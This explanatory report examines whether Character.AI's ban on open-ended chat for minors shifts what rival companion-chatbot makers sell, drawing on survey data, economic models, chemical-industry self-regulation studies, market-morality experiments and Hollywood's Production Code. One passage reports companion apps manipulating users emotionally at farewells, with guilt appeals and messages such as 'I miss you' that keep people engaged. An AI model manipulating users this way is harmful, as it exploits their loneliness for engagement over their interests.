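# Can one AI company's restraint on companion products change what its rivals sell?

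## What is the question, and what would count as a shift in norms?

A companion chatbot is an AI system that people use for a continuing personal relationship, as a friend, a partner or a favourite character, and only secondarily for tasks. Some companies refuse to offer romantic or sexual chat, or refuse to offer it to minors, while others have built businesses on such chat. The question is whether a company that limits its own product changes what its rivals sell or mostly loses customers to them.

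Evidence for the second answer appeared within months of a decision by Character.AI, a Californian company whose users chat with AI characters. In October 2025 it announced that it would close open-ended chat to anyone under 18. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the company hoped to set a "precedent" for teen safety. Teenagers asked for alternatives on Reddit, where small developers went looking for young users. One of these developers, Dennis Colley, launched a companion site called HereHaven in January 2026. "I'm totally trying to capitalise on it," he says in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026).

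### What the products are and who uses them

A companion chatbot runs on a large language model, the same kind of text-generating program that runs ChatGPT. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining companion chatbot*, developers add a persona, a store of memories from past conversations, and human-like cues. At Character.AI, the cues included typing indicators, an occasional "um", and pauses that imitate a person composing a reply. Unlike a general assistant, which answers a question and stops, a companion picks up last week's subject without prompting.

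The limits of the category are harder to settle, and two American states define them differently. California's law, signed on October 13, 2025, covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across several interactions. New York's narrower law applies only to systems that remember earlier sessions, ask emotional questions unprompted, and keep up a dialogue about the user's personal life. Both laws exclude customer service bots, and both classify a system by what it does, regardless of how it is advertised.

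The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Character.AI*, a risk assessment from the American children's charity Common Sense Media, separates "social AI companions", whose main purpose is to meet social needs, from general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Others doubt that this distinction is very useful. Linthicum (2026) writes in *AI Companions*, the report of a workshop that Stanford University organised with the AI company Anthropic, that companionship is "a mode of use, not only a product category". The Virginia Division of Legislative Services (2026) published a similar finding for the state's lawmakers, that the harms come from the underlying technology and its design, so a policy that treats "AI companions" as a separate thing makes little sense. The definition determines who counts as a rival. Character.AI competes with a few hundred specialist apps under the narrow definition,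 and also with OpenAI and Google under the broad one.

Survey figures support the broad definition. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) puts companion users at 27% of American adults who use the internet, but this includes anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, the most common being entertainment. A fifth of these users had turned to a chatbot when lonely and 9% had used one for romantic chat, or roughly 5% and 2.4% of adult internet users. For the report, Rainie and Husser (2026) surveyed 1,000 companion users in May 2026, with a margin of error of 3.68 points. Of these, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI. Since about half regularly use only one chatbot, most of this companionship probably takes place on general assistants, where a specialist app's limits have no effect.

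Young people use companions more. In a Gallup survey of over 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% had used AI as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). The only figure for younger children is less precise, because it comes from a survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17 that does not distinguish companions from homework helpers (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026, *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion*).

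### How they earn money

Most companion apps are free to start. Seewa AI, which the Paris developer Noé Campo built in three weeks, allows ten free messages a day and then charges $12.49 or $24.99 a month. Character.AI's optional subscription costs $9.99. Fewer than 5% of users across the category subscribe, according to research by the advertising-quality firm Deepsee.io that Rijo cites. The rest bring in money mainly through advertising, and advertising firms have begun to sell placements inside the conversations. Some apps also sell extras, and the Autonomy Institute, a British research organisation, has asked regulators to ban one kind, the paid "relationship upgrade".

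Nobody has a firm total for the market. The research firm Appfigures counted 337 companion apps with revenue in mid-2025. It put consumer spending at $82 million in the first half of that year, up 64% on the year before. According to Rijo, romantic and adult apps alone took in $162.8 million in six months a year later. Yet the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, estimated the sector's 2024 revenue at about £1.3 billion in the United Kingdom alone. The app figures and the institute's estimate cannot be measuring the same thing. App counts like these would miss payments made directly to websites, and many of the least restricted services are websites.

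Subscriptions and advertising both bring in more money when users have long conversations and return often. A company that limits its own product therefore usually gives up some revenue, though how much depends on the limit.

### Which limits are in dispute

People who agree on most other questions about companion products still disagree about sexual content for adults. Participants in the Stanford workshop split over how far companies should restrict erotic role-play between an adult and a chatbot. Companies have also taken different approaches. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, gave paying subscribers a sexualised anime character, according to the consumer group Public Citizen, while OpenAI planned an adult mode for ChatGPT and then shelved it.

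Romantic personas are a separate problem from explicit content, since a chatbot can play a devoted girlfriend without producing any. Workshop participants did not agree on how much emotional intimacy a companion should encourage. The difference between a companion and a friendly assistant is small here, and a company can turn one into the other by changing a model's tone.

Restricting minors' access is the most widely supported limit and the most awkward to enforce. Character.AI closed open-ended chat to under-18s. ChatGPT still lets them chat, but OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes software that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 and, if so, applies extra safeguards. Both policies depend on age assurance, meaning any method of estimating or checking a user's age. Smaller sites often only ask users to tick a box. Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs a role-play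 app from Romania, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that stronger checks would only drive users away.

A company could also limit design that discourages people from leaving. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School analysed 1,200 farewells across the six most-downloaded companion apps and found emotional manipulation, such as an appeal to guilt, in 37.4% of the replies. In a follow-up study, these tactics raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Campo's system emails users who have been silent for a few days with lines such as "I miss you". This limit gets less attention than the others, although it affects revenue most directly. A company could bar every minor from its service and still use all of these tactics on adults.

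### Five terms

Character.AI's ban is an example of unilateral restraint, a limit that one company puts on its own product while rivals remain free to sell what it won't. Such restraint need not be voluntary, and several families had sued Character.AI before it acted. The ban was still unilateral because it did not bind HereHaven.

Self-regulation is when an industry writes rules and enforces them on its own members, usually through a trade body, as Hollywood's studios did with their Production Code from the 1930s. An industry norm is a looser limit, which may be unwritten, that most sellers keep and expect others to keep. Breaking it brings criticism or punishment. For example, the large AI developers refuse to help users make biological weapons, and a company whose model does help can expect public criticism.

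Displacement happens when customers refused by one seller go to another seller of the same thing, as when a 16-year-old leaves Character.AI for HereHaven. A gatekeeper is a business that rivals must pass through to reach customers, as phone apps must with Apple's and Google's app stores. Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, would like those stores to be the first to check ages, according to *Interview with Character.AI CEO Karan Anand* in the newsletter themediabrain.

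### Four possible outcomes

If rivals follow, a customer refused by one company is soon refused by most of the others, and a company that still sells the product has to explain why. Only this outcome produces an industry norm.

Alternatively, the refused customers may move to rivals that keep selling the product. The first company has then changed its own conduct and legal exposure, but not much about what people can buy. Some customers will give the product up instead, so displacement is a matter of degree. In the Elon survey, 36% of adult companion users said they would not miss talking to AI about personal matters at all, and 24% said they would miss it a lot. This hints at how many might give it up, but people's predictions about themselves are weak evidence of what they would do.

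The market could also split. Well-known companies would adopt the limit because they have reputations, investors and lawyers to think about, while small sellers would serve the customers those companies turn away. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism describes something close to this, with dozens of small platforms opening as larger companies tightened their safeguards. A split is easy to mistake for a norm because the companies that journalists and legislators watch all appear to behave alike.

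Finally, the restrained company may reverse itself. Anand told TIME in November 2025 that Character.AI would bring back typed chat for under-18s once the technology had improved enough. A reversal for that reason would mean something different from one that followed a loss of customers to HereHaven and similar services, even if the product looked the same afterwards.

These outcomes can follow one another. Customers may leave in the first month and rivals may adopt the limit in the second year, or the losses may lead the company to drop the limit before any rival has had time to copy it, so a conclusion drawn after six months can be wrong by the third year.

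Whether "most sellers" follow a norm also depends on whether one counts companies or revenue. The top tenth of companion apps take 89% of the category's revenue, so a norm followed by a few dozen companies could cover nearly all the money while hundreds of others ignore it. That might be enough for adult spending, but not for a determined teenager, who could turn to a small platform. OpenCharacter, which its developer ran alone until selling it, has 100,000 users by the developer's count.

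A written limit also may not hold in practice, so only companies' conduct can show that a norm exists. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, yet nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot or companion. Deepsee.io found that 60% of 4,346 companion apps carried a store rating that classes them as accessible to minors. Companies supply those ratings themselves.

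### How to tell influence from coincidence

Suppose a year after one company adopts a limit, most of its rivals have similar limits. The first company may have caused that, or all of them may have reacted to the same event. Four tests help separate these explanations, though none is conclusive alone.

The simplest test is who moved first. A company cannot have followed a rival that acted later, and this rules out a surprising number of claims of leadership. But acting later is weak evidence of following. California's governor signed the companion chatbot law 16 days before Character.AI announced its ban, so a rival that acted after both may have been responding to the law rather than the ban. The result also depends on using the right date. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction for ChatGPT about twelve weeks after the ban, but it had announced in September 2025, about six weeks before the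 ban, that it was building the system, so the ban cannot have prompted that plan.

The reasons rivals give are worth reading, but with some suspicion. Companies seldom credit a competitor, and a company in court has good reason not to say that a lawsuit changed its product. When Character.AI announced the ban, it cited questions from regulators. A few weeks later, Anand told TIME that the timing had nothing to do with the legal cases and cited new research on the risks of long-term chatbot use. The two accounts are compatible, since a regulator's inquiry is not a lawsuit, but nobody outside the company can tell how much each reason mattered. A stated reason is stronger evidence when giving it could hurt the speaker, as admitting to copying a competitor could.

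Common causes are the largest obstacle to showing that one company's restraint influenced its rivals. In the autumn of 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, was investigating how the chatbots of seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, affect children. Meta announced new parental controls for its AI characters in the same period, after Reuters reported on internal guidelines that allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. These rivals might have acted as they did even if Character.AI had done nothing. The best evidence of influence would be a rival that adopted the limit even though the lawsuits, bills and inquiries did not reach it, perhaps because it was in another country. Comparing the limits themselves also helps. Meta gave parents controls, OpenAI adjusts what a suspected minor sees, and Character.AI closed its chat to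 minors, and these differences suggest shared pressure more than imitation.

The last test is whether the limit remains after the pressure eases. A company that restricts itself only to avoid a law has less reason to continue when the bill dies, whereas a norm should hold because rivals and customers have come to expect it. Persistence alone doesn't prove a norm, since a company that has paid for an age-checking system may keep it out of inertia. This test can't yet be applied to companion chatbots because the pressure has not eased. Character.AI still had its ban in place in 2026, but Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued the company that May, and the GUARD Act, a bill to bar all minors from AI companions, was before Congress.

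## Why would a rival follow, and why would it not?

The whole companion industry faces lawsuits, bills and inquiries, yet some companies have restricted their products while others recruit the customers those companies turn away. Much of the difference depends on what each seller would lose and save by limiting its product.

### What it costs to follow

Imagine two companies that each make a yearly profit of 100 from romantic chat. One of them is considering whether to stop. It would lose the profit, but it would also escape the fines, damages and bad publicity it can expect if it carries on. It has a reason to stop if

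profit given up < (chance of a penalty × size of the penalty) + reputational loss avoided.

Suppose the company sees a 10% chance of a penalty of 900 and estimates the damage to its reputation at 30. Carrying on has an expected cost of 120, which is more than the 100 it would give up by stopping, so it should stop.

Now suppose its competitor stops first. If 40% of the competitor's customers move to the remaining company and are worth as much to it, that company earns 140. The competitor's withdrawal has raised the cost of stopping to 140, but stopping would still save 120 in legal risk, so the remaining company carries on.

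The earnings a rival would give up by following increase as more companies leave. If five equal sellers each earn 100, and 40% of each departing company's customers spread evenly over the remaining sellers, those sellers earn 110 each after one company leaves, about 125 after two, and about 150 after three. If a fourth leaves, the last seller earns about 209.

A limit therefore spreads only if the cost of carrying on without it also rises, and one company's withdrawal can raise that cost. Regulators learn that the limit is workable, lawyers for injured users can hold other companies to the same standard, and journalists have fewer companies to write about. If the chance of a penalty rises from 10% to 15% in the two-company example, carrying on costs the rival 165, which is more than the 140 it earns, so it follows.

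These numbers are only illustrative. A seller that drops romantic personas may keep many of its customers on a tamer product, which lowers the cost of following. Age checks add to that cost. The windfall may also be smaller than 40 if the refused customers are teenagers who can't pay for a subscription.

### What happens to total harm

One company's restraint can reduce harm even if no rival copies it, provided enough of the refused customers give the product up. The share who go to rivals instead is the diversion ratio, a measure that competition authorities use when they assess mergers. Call it d. If a customer suffers harm h at the restrained company and would suffer h′ at a rival, each customer turned away reduces total harm, on average, by

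h − d·h′.

When h′ is 1.5 times h, the restraint removes no harm at a diversion ratio of about 0.67, and above that ratio total harm rises. The table shows the harm removed when a company turns away 1,000 customers who each suffer one unit of harm from its product. A minus sign means total harm goes up.

| Share who go to a rival (d) | Rival half as harmful | Rival equally harmful | Rival 1.5 times as harmful | Rival 3 times as harmful |
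|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 900 | 800 | 700 | 400 |
| 0.4 | 800 | 600 | 400 | −200 |
| 0.8 | 600 | 200 | −200 | −1,400 |

Restraint can't raise total harm unless the rivals' products are more harmful than those of the company that withdrew. For minors they may well be, because many small sites have weak age checks. But a small site's chatbot may be less absorbing than the one the customer lost, in which case its harm (h′) could be lower than the original's (h).

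The table's arithmetic also applies when a second or third company adopts the limit. Refused customers then have fewer places to go, so d falls, but the remaining sellers may be the most careless ones. If d drops from 0.8 to 0.4 while the harm at those sellers doubles from 1.5 to 3, total harm is still 200 higher than before anyone withdrew.

The formula counts only existing customers, who already have a habit. A 13-year-old who never starts using a well-known app may be much less likely than they are to look for an obscure one. The formula also assumes that the product does harm on balance. For adults who benefit from a companion, h is negative and turning them away is a loss.

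### Restraint that heads off a law

Companies often restrict themselves because they expect the government to restrict them otherwise. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, compared lawmaking to entry into a market. Organising and lobbying for a law is costly, so consumers will do it only if they would gain enough from the law. An industry can therefore keep them from lobbying by giving them part of what they want in advance.

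Suppose a strict law would be worth 50 to campaigners and would cost them 20 to win. If companies adopt a voluntary limit worth 31 to campaigners, the law would add only 19, so campaigning for it is no longer worthwhile. The companies have avoided the strict law with a limit worth about three-fifths as much to campaigners. The industry keeps its opponents out by making them better off, whereas in ordinary models of entry an established company keeps out a newcomer by making entry less rewarding.

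Maxwell and his colleagues tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups as a stand-in for the threat of regulation, and found that a greater threat led companies to release less. The stand-in is imperfect because members may also be customers, employees or neighbours who put pressure on a company even when no law is likely.

Better evidence supports the claim that a modest concession weakens demand for a law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, a study in the American Political Science Review, describes experiments in which fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking stricter rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

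That last result gives a company that has already restricted itself a reason to recruit its rivals, since its own restraint does little to prevent a law while others carry on. But each rival would rather let the others hold back, because if their restraint is enough to prevent a law, a company that stays out avoids the law too and keeps its profits. A company needs to join only if staying out would lead to a law, which is plausible for OpenAI or Character.AI and much less so for the hundreds of small companion apps.

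### Restraint that invites a law

A company may also restrict itself because it wants a law that its rivals will find hard to meet. In *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, Denicolò (2008) worked out when this would make sense. In his model, two companies make the same product, and each can use a cheap, harmful method or a cleaner, more expensive one. The government would like to ban the harmful method if the clean one is cheap enough, but only the companies know what the clean one costs. One company is better at the clean method than the other.

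That company switches before any rule requires it and loses money by doing so. The government infers that the clean method is fairly cheap, since a company facing high costs would have been less willing to take the loss, and it bans the harmful method. The rival must then switch too, at greater expense, and the company that moved early recovers what it lost.

Economists call this last step raising rivals' costs, and Denicolò credits the classic account of it to a 1983 paper by Salop and Scheffman. It can be profitable even for a company whose own costs go up. In one of Denicolò's examples, the highest price any buyer would pay is 1, and the harmful method costs nothing. If the clean method costs the efficient company 1/8 per unit and its rival 3/8, his formulas imply that both companies earn the same profit before the harmful method is banned. With that profit set at 100, the efficient company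 earns about 127 after the ban and its rival about 14. The rival cuts its output, and the price rises from 0.33 to 0.50.

For the theory to hold, the government must be unsure of the cost and unwilling to regulate based on what it already knows. The efficient company must have a large enough advantage to gain from a ban, and must care enough about profits after the ban to accept a loss before it. If profits after the ban matter a great deal, even a company with high costs will sometimes switch early as a bluff, and the government may then ban something it should have allowed. Denicolò accepts that these conditions are restrictive and offers the theory as a complement to explanations based on consumers' concerns or on preventing a law.

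He gives two cases that seem to fit. In 1992 California tightened its petrol standards over the objections of the refiners' trade association. Arco, the largest refiner, supported the change. It had developed a cleaner petrol in the 1980s and asked the regulator to base the new standard on it. The industry became more concentrated afterwards. In the mid-1980s the chemical company DuPont, which held patents on the substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons, broke with other makers of chlorofluorocarbons and lobbied for tighter rules on them.

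Lobbying helps tell the two theories apart. A company that restricts itself to avoid a law would prefer that the law never passed, whereas one in Arco's position would ask for it. A companion maker that already runs its own age-estimation software might welcome a law requiring such checks, because a solo developer would find them much harder to afford. This kind of restraint changes what rivals sell by leading to a law, whether or not rivals come to share any view about what is acceptable.

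### A reputation that rivals share

Companies in the same industry can also suffer for each other's mistakes. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), measured this in the American chemical industry. In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The industry's trade association responded in 1989 with a code of conduct called Responsible Care. A vice-president of Dow Chemical explained that "if another company had an accident, all of us would be hurt".

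Barnett and King studied how the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations moved in the five days after each of 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000, excluding Bhopal itself. Before Bhopal, other companies in the same line of business lost about 0.3% of their share price after an average accident. The average loss was about 1.1% between Bhopal and the code, and negligible after the code. They checked whether memories of Bhopal had faded and found no sign that they had. Still, their models explain only 1% to 2% of the movement in share prices, so the estimates concern a small effect in very noisy data.

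A company that could be hurt by a competitor's scandal has a reason to want that competitor restrained. The Federal Trade Commission's chatbot inquiry covered seven companies at once, so companion makers share some of this risk. But Barnett and King also found that companies outside the code gained as much protection as its members, because accidents at member companies did less damage to the whole industry than before. A reputational gain that a company gets whether or not it follows gives it no reason to follow.

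### Codes without penalties

Responsible Care did little to improve how its members behaved. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members with non-members using official records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. The companies that joined tended to be larger and better known, and were dirtier than others in their sector.

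Members then cut their emissions no faster than non-members. In some of King and Lenox's models, members cut them more slowly, but that difference disappeared once they controlled for fixed differences between companies. King and Lenox are more confident that the code did no good than that it did harm. Emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so the code would have appeared to work to anyone who looked only at its members.

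King and Lenox blame the lack of penalties. Members assessed their own progress and reported it to the trade association, which had never expelled anyone for falling short. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". A dirty company could join, look much like a clean one to outsiders, and use its membership as insurance against criticism.

They contrast this with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the nuclear industry set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The institute had few members, regulation already limited competition between them, and a government regulator backed it. The institute twice gave that regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

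Taken together, the two chemical studies found that the code protected share prices without improving conduct. In *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, an article from the Tuck School of Business, King worries that such programmes may win "undue credence" with regulators. He thinks effective programmes need credible penalties, outside verification, open information, and customers or regulators who know enough to tell a good programme from a bad one. Responsible Care adopted compulsory third-party certification in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

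A code for companion chatbots would face a harder version of the same problem. The chemical study was possible because American law makes plants report their emissions. Nobody publishes comparable figures on how many 14-year-olds a chatbot flirts with, so a company could sign a code and carry on as before with little chance of being caught.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

The arithmetic so far is based only on profit, but the people who run companies also have views about right and wrong. They may justify selling a product they dislike by saying that refusing is pointless because someone else will sell it. Economists have run lab experiments to test whether this replacement argument changes what people do.

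Much of this work responds to a 2013 experiment in which Falk and Szech gave participants a choice between €10 and saving a mouse's life. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have been killed. When people chose on their own, 45.9% took the money. When buyers and sellers bargained over how to split €20 and any deal killed a mouse, the figure was 75.9%. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

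Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, noticed that in the original experiment the people choosing alone had decided once, while the bargainers had played ten rounds. They had 604 students in Zurich choose with or without a market, either once or ten times. Participants could take up to 20 Swiss francs for themselves or have the researchers give 60 francs towards surgery for a leprosy patient in India. The original difference reappeared, but it was caused by repetition rather than the market. This offers little reassurance about companies, because they make the same decision every quarter.

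Neither experiment tests the replacement argument very well, because each trader could strike only one deal at a time and a refusal therefore prevented some harm. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024) varied that limit in an experiment where every trade cancelled a donation to UNICEF for measles vaccines. In one version each person could trade a single unit, and in another up to three, in a market scaled up to match. In a third, any trader could supply the whole market alone, so no one person's refusal changed the total.

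Some trades earned the trader almost nothing and did comparatively great harm. Only 16% of participants attempted them in the single-unit market and 32% in the three-unit market, but 83% did in the market where anyone could replace anyone else. Total trade in that market was statistically indistinguishable from what purely selfish people would have produced.

The researchers also checked whether a few ruthless traders had caused the collapse. They built a group entirely of people with middling moral preferences, told them so, and saw the same collapse. In another version, they showed participants selected results from earlier sessions, and those who came to believe that more of the others were trading also traded more.

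Participants rated trading as about equally inappropriate in all the markets, but in the third they traded anyway. Companion software resembles that third market, because an app needs no new factory to take on the customers a rival refuses. If the result carries over, a company's staff could agree that a product is wrong and still sell it.

Other experiments are more encouraging. Ziegler and colleagues report a 2015 finding by Bartling, Weber and Yao that fair and unfair versions of a product can coexist in a market. Swiss participants chose the fair version about 14 percentage points less often when buying in the market than when deciding alone, so competition weakened their concern for fairness but did not remove it. Some customers will apparently stay with a restrained seller, though in that experiment too each person could trade only one unit.

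Bartling and Özdemir asked whether a clear social norm defeats the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. In their working paper, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), they reported that people did not use this excuse where a norm marked the selfish act as immoral, and were more inclined to use it where no norm existed. In the published version (2023), they wrote more cautiously that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm can limit the excuse.

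This is hard to reconcile with the vaccine experiment, in which people broke an existing norm. Perhaps only a very clear norm holds up in a market where everyone is replaceable, but these studies don't establish that. If Bartling and Özdemir are right, "someone else will" should be a weaker excuse for selling romantic chatbots to children, which most people condemn, than for selling erotic role-play to adults, which people disagree about.

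The results also depend heavily on how researchers set up the experiment. For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Christoph Huber and colleagues invited research teams to design their own tests of whether competition makes people behave worse, then ran 45 of the designs online with 18,123 participants. On average competition had a small negative effect, but its size varied a good deal from one design to another. A single striking result, whether about mice or vaccines, therefore deserves less weight than its numbers alone would justify.

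The participants were students or online volunteers, not people running companies. They made their decisions alone, in an hour or two, for small sums and without the risk of lawsuits or press coverage. A chief executive answers to investors, which might make the excuse more tempting, but also to courts, employees and perhaps family. The experiments can't show which pressure is stronger, but they do give some reason to think that the excuse affects how ordinary people behave, including those who work at companies.

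### Whether a few companies can tip the rest

Norms sometimes change suddenly once enough people have switched. In a 2018 study by Damon Centola and colleagues, *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, small online groups settled on a shared name for a person in a picture. The researchers then planted participants who insisted on a different name. Once the planted participants made up about a quarter of a group, the rest generally switched to the new name, while smaller minorities failed to change it.

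Centola's participants earned money by matching each other, so each person who switched gave the others more reason to switch. Companion makers face the opposite incentive, because each company that adopts a limit leaves more customers for those that don't. Centola's findings therefore don't show that a quarter of companion makers could get the rest to follow.

*Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments* (2021), by James Andreoni and colleagues, is a closer comparison because participants had to weigh a private gain against a penalty for being different. Their preferences gradually shifted away from an established norm, but anyone who abandoned it too early was penalized. A simple threshold model correctly predicted in 96% of cases whether a group would change its norm. Harmful norms often survived even when participants set the penalty themselves, because they set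 it too high. Helping a group see that everyone would gain from the change made it more likely.

The same logic applies to the five sellers described earlier, whose profits rise from 100 to 110, 125, 150 and finally 209 as the others leave. Suppose each of them initially expects staying in the market to cost 90. If every withdrawal adds 15 to that cost, it rises to 105 after the first departure, which is still less than the 110 each remaining company earns, so nobody follows. If every withdrawal adds 40, the cost rises to 130, 170, 210 and then 250, which exceeds the profit each time, so each company in turn does better to stop. In both cases the first company gave up 100 to avoid an expected cost of 90, so it needed some other reason to leave.

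## How did Hollywood's studios come to keep one code, and why did it end?

Around 1920 Gus Metzger, who ran the Rivoli cinema in Portland, Oregon, tried showing his customers "clean" pictures. According to the Oregon Theater Project's *The Stubborn Liability of Exhibitors*, two heavily censored films, *Last of the Mohicans* and *Mother of Mine*, earned him little. He then showed *Disraeli*, starring the well-regarded actor George Arliss. The people who came enjoyed it, but it flopped too. Metzger said that "the box office tells the story", yet he had kept showing such pictures after the first two did poorly.

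*Cleaner Movies*, an editorial in an American newspaper, reported that many other owners said frankly that attendance rose whenever they announced a risqué film. It predicted that the gain would fade as respectable customers stopped coming, and some owners agreed. Film Year Book (1925) quotes a Mr Harrison of Waco, Texas, who said that "clean shows and the children built my theater". In a survey that Exhibitors Herald (1925) published, nearly all the filmgoers said they liked any kind of picture, "just so they are clean". Perhaps they gave interviewers the respectable answer but still bought tickets for risqué films.

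Three films are thin evidence, especially since a film can flop for reasons unrelated to its morals. It is clearer that one owner's refusal, or even one city's ban, did not keep a film from the public. In 1909 officials in Bayonne, New Jersey, banned a film about the murder of a missionary, but it was still doing well elsewhere in 1911, according to *The Recruiting Stations of Vice*, a history of the early film business. From late 1908 an alliance of leading producers tried to improve public taste, partly with educational films. The middlemen who rented films to cinemas later testified in court that audiences did not want the educational films.

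### Why the studios acted together

Censors gave the studios a reason to cooperate. Chicago passed the first film censorship ordinance in 1907, and in 1915 the Supreme Court ruled that the constitutional right to free speech did not cover films. In 1921 legislators in 37 states introduced almost a hundred censorship bills. A studio that sold the same film across the country might have to cut it differently for each state and city. Censorship hurt cinema owners too. The Oregon Theater Project's *Portland Motion Picture Censorship* records that in 1916 Jensen and Von Herberg, who owned many theatres in the Northwest, balked at a $200,000 investment because the censorship rules were so contradictory "that a man doesn't know where he stands".

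In 1922 the studios set up a trade association, the Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America, and paid Will Hays, a former Postmaster General, $100,000 a year to run it. This was self-regulation under the kind of threat that Maxwell and his colleagues modelled. Hays stopped state censorship from spreading but could not abolish the existing boards. Seven states and many cities had them, and together they covered more than 60% of the studios' domestic sales.

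The film historian Richard Maltby argues in *The Production Code and the Hays Office* that the association's large studios worried far more about antitrust law than about morals. They made films, distributed them and owned many of the best theatres. They also practised block booking, which forced independent theatres to take a package of films to get the ones they wanted. Small theatre owners whose neighbours complained about "sex-smut" blamed block booking and asked for federal regulation. Promising cleaner films would cost the studios much less than changing how they did business.

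In 1924 Hays asked studios to check with his office before they adapted a book or play. In 1927 a committee of producers listed 11 subjects to avoid and 26 to handle with care, drawing on what censors already cut. Colonel Jason Joy, who ran the association's office in Hollywood, could only give advice, but he could point out that studios saved money by not shooting scenes that censors would remove. Studios gave up almost no profit by leaving out such scenes.

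Sound strengthened his argument. A local censor could cut a few feet from a silent film, but cutting an early sound film put the voices out of sync with the picture. Owners wired about 7,500 theatres for sound in 1929, more than half the country's total. The producers now wanted firmer guidance, but they also hoped for looser rules, because characters who could talk could discuss delicate subjects tactfully.

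Two men with different aims drafted what became the Production Code. Father Daniel Lord, a Jesuit priest, wanted films to improve people. He argued that cinemas, unlike bookshops or Broadway theatres, could not confine a work to one class of customer, so every film had to suit everyone. Irving Thalberg, head of production at Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer (MGM), replied that films only entertained. Each man had a different audience in mind. About 70% of the large studios' revenue came from first-run theatres, the big-city theatres that showed new films first, where adults filled most of the seats. Children went to neighbourhood and small-town theatres.

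The association published the Code on March 31, 1930. It opened with general principles, among them that no picture should "lower the moral standards of those who see it", and then listed what studios could not show. Enforcement was weak by design. Studios did not have to submit scripts, and they could appeal rulings to a jury of production chiefs from the other studios, who knew that their own films might come before the same jury.

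### How lax were the early years?

In the usual account, the studios ignored the Code until 1934. The publisher's description of historian Thomas Doherty's *Pre-Code Hollywood* (1999), on Barnes & Noble's site, claims that the studios broke its rules "with impunity and inventiveness" for four years. Sight & Sound's *Pre-Code* (2014) describes unusually realistic films that provoked a climactic battle over censorship.

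At first the studios submitted scripts voluntarily, but within months some had stopped. Companies that relied more on neighbourhood theatres cooperated more. By October 1930 Warner Bros. was sending in neither scripts nor finished films. As the Depression cut audiences, studios needed quick returns, which racy films earned in the first-run theatres. When Joy read the script of *Red-Headed Woman*, a comedy in which Jean Harlow's character sleeps her way into high society and gets away with it, he feared that other studios would start "trying to figure out ways of topping this particular picture". A new head of production at Paramount decided to be "as daring as possible" and signed Mae West, whom New York police had arrested for indecency a few years earlier.

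Hays complained in August 1932 about pressure for "sex pictures". The producer Joe Schenck told him that if the association insisted on real obedience, producers would drop the Code "even at the expense of having censorship in every State in the Union". A month later Joy reported that 24 of the most prominent of the 111 films in production dealt with illicit sex. The threat of law had made the studios sign a code, but many would not give up much income to keep it.

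Maltby (2003), in *More Sinned Against than Sinning*, calls the four "lawless" years from 1930 to 1934 a myth. One influential account of those years relied on about 25 films, roughly 1% of Hollywood's output. The Code administrators' own files show that they altered films throughout the period, sometimes fundamentally, and became stricter over time. In September 1931 the association made studios submit every script and barred new gangster films. By then, censor boards were making 30% to 50% fewer cuts than before the Code. Maltby thinks public opinion became stricter faster than the films did, so the industry fell further behind it even while improving. He also suspects that in 1934 the industry exaggerated its earlier faults to make its reform look more impressive.

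He has the better evidence, because the files record what happened to individual films. But he goes too far when he writes that studio staff did not resist the Code, since his own earlier chapter describes Warner Bros. as the last "intransigent opponent" of full enforcement. Most likely, studios accepted that somebody would vet their scripts but fought over how much they had to heed the objections.

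In both accounts, the rules tightened each time the threat from outsiders had just grown. The 1931 changes followed a wave of protest over gangster films. By the end of 1932, nearly forty religious and educational organisations had called for federal regulation of the industry. In March 1933, with the banks closed and a new president in office, Hays warned the company heads that only stricter enforcement could keep the government out of their films and their finances. His office then changed the wording of its letters from "it is recommended" to "it is inadmissible". No studio in these years seems to have tightened its standards because a competitor had done so.

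### What changed in 1934

The Catholic Church supplied the decisive pressure, with help from inside the industry. Joseph Breen, a Catholic publicist who worked for Hays, wrote constantly to priests and Catholic editors about how to frighten the producers. In April 1934 a committee of bishops announced the Legion of Decency, whose members pledged to stay away from films that offended "decency and Christian morality". The only large boycott was in Philadelphia, where Warner Bros. owned many theatres. Newspapers reported that receipts fell by 40%. Breen, who had helped plan the campaign, sent the studio heads almost daily bulletins about its progress.

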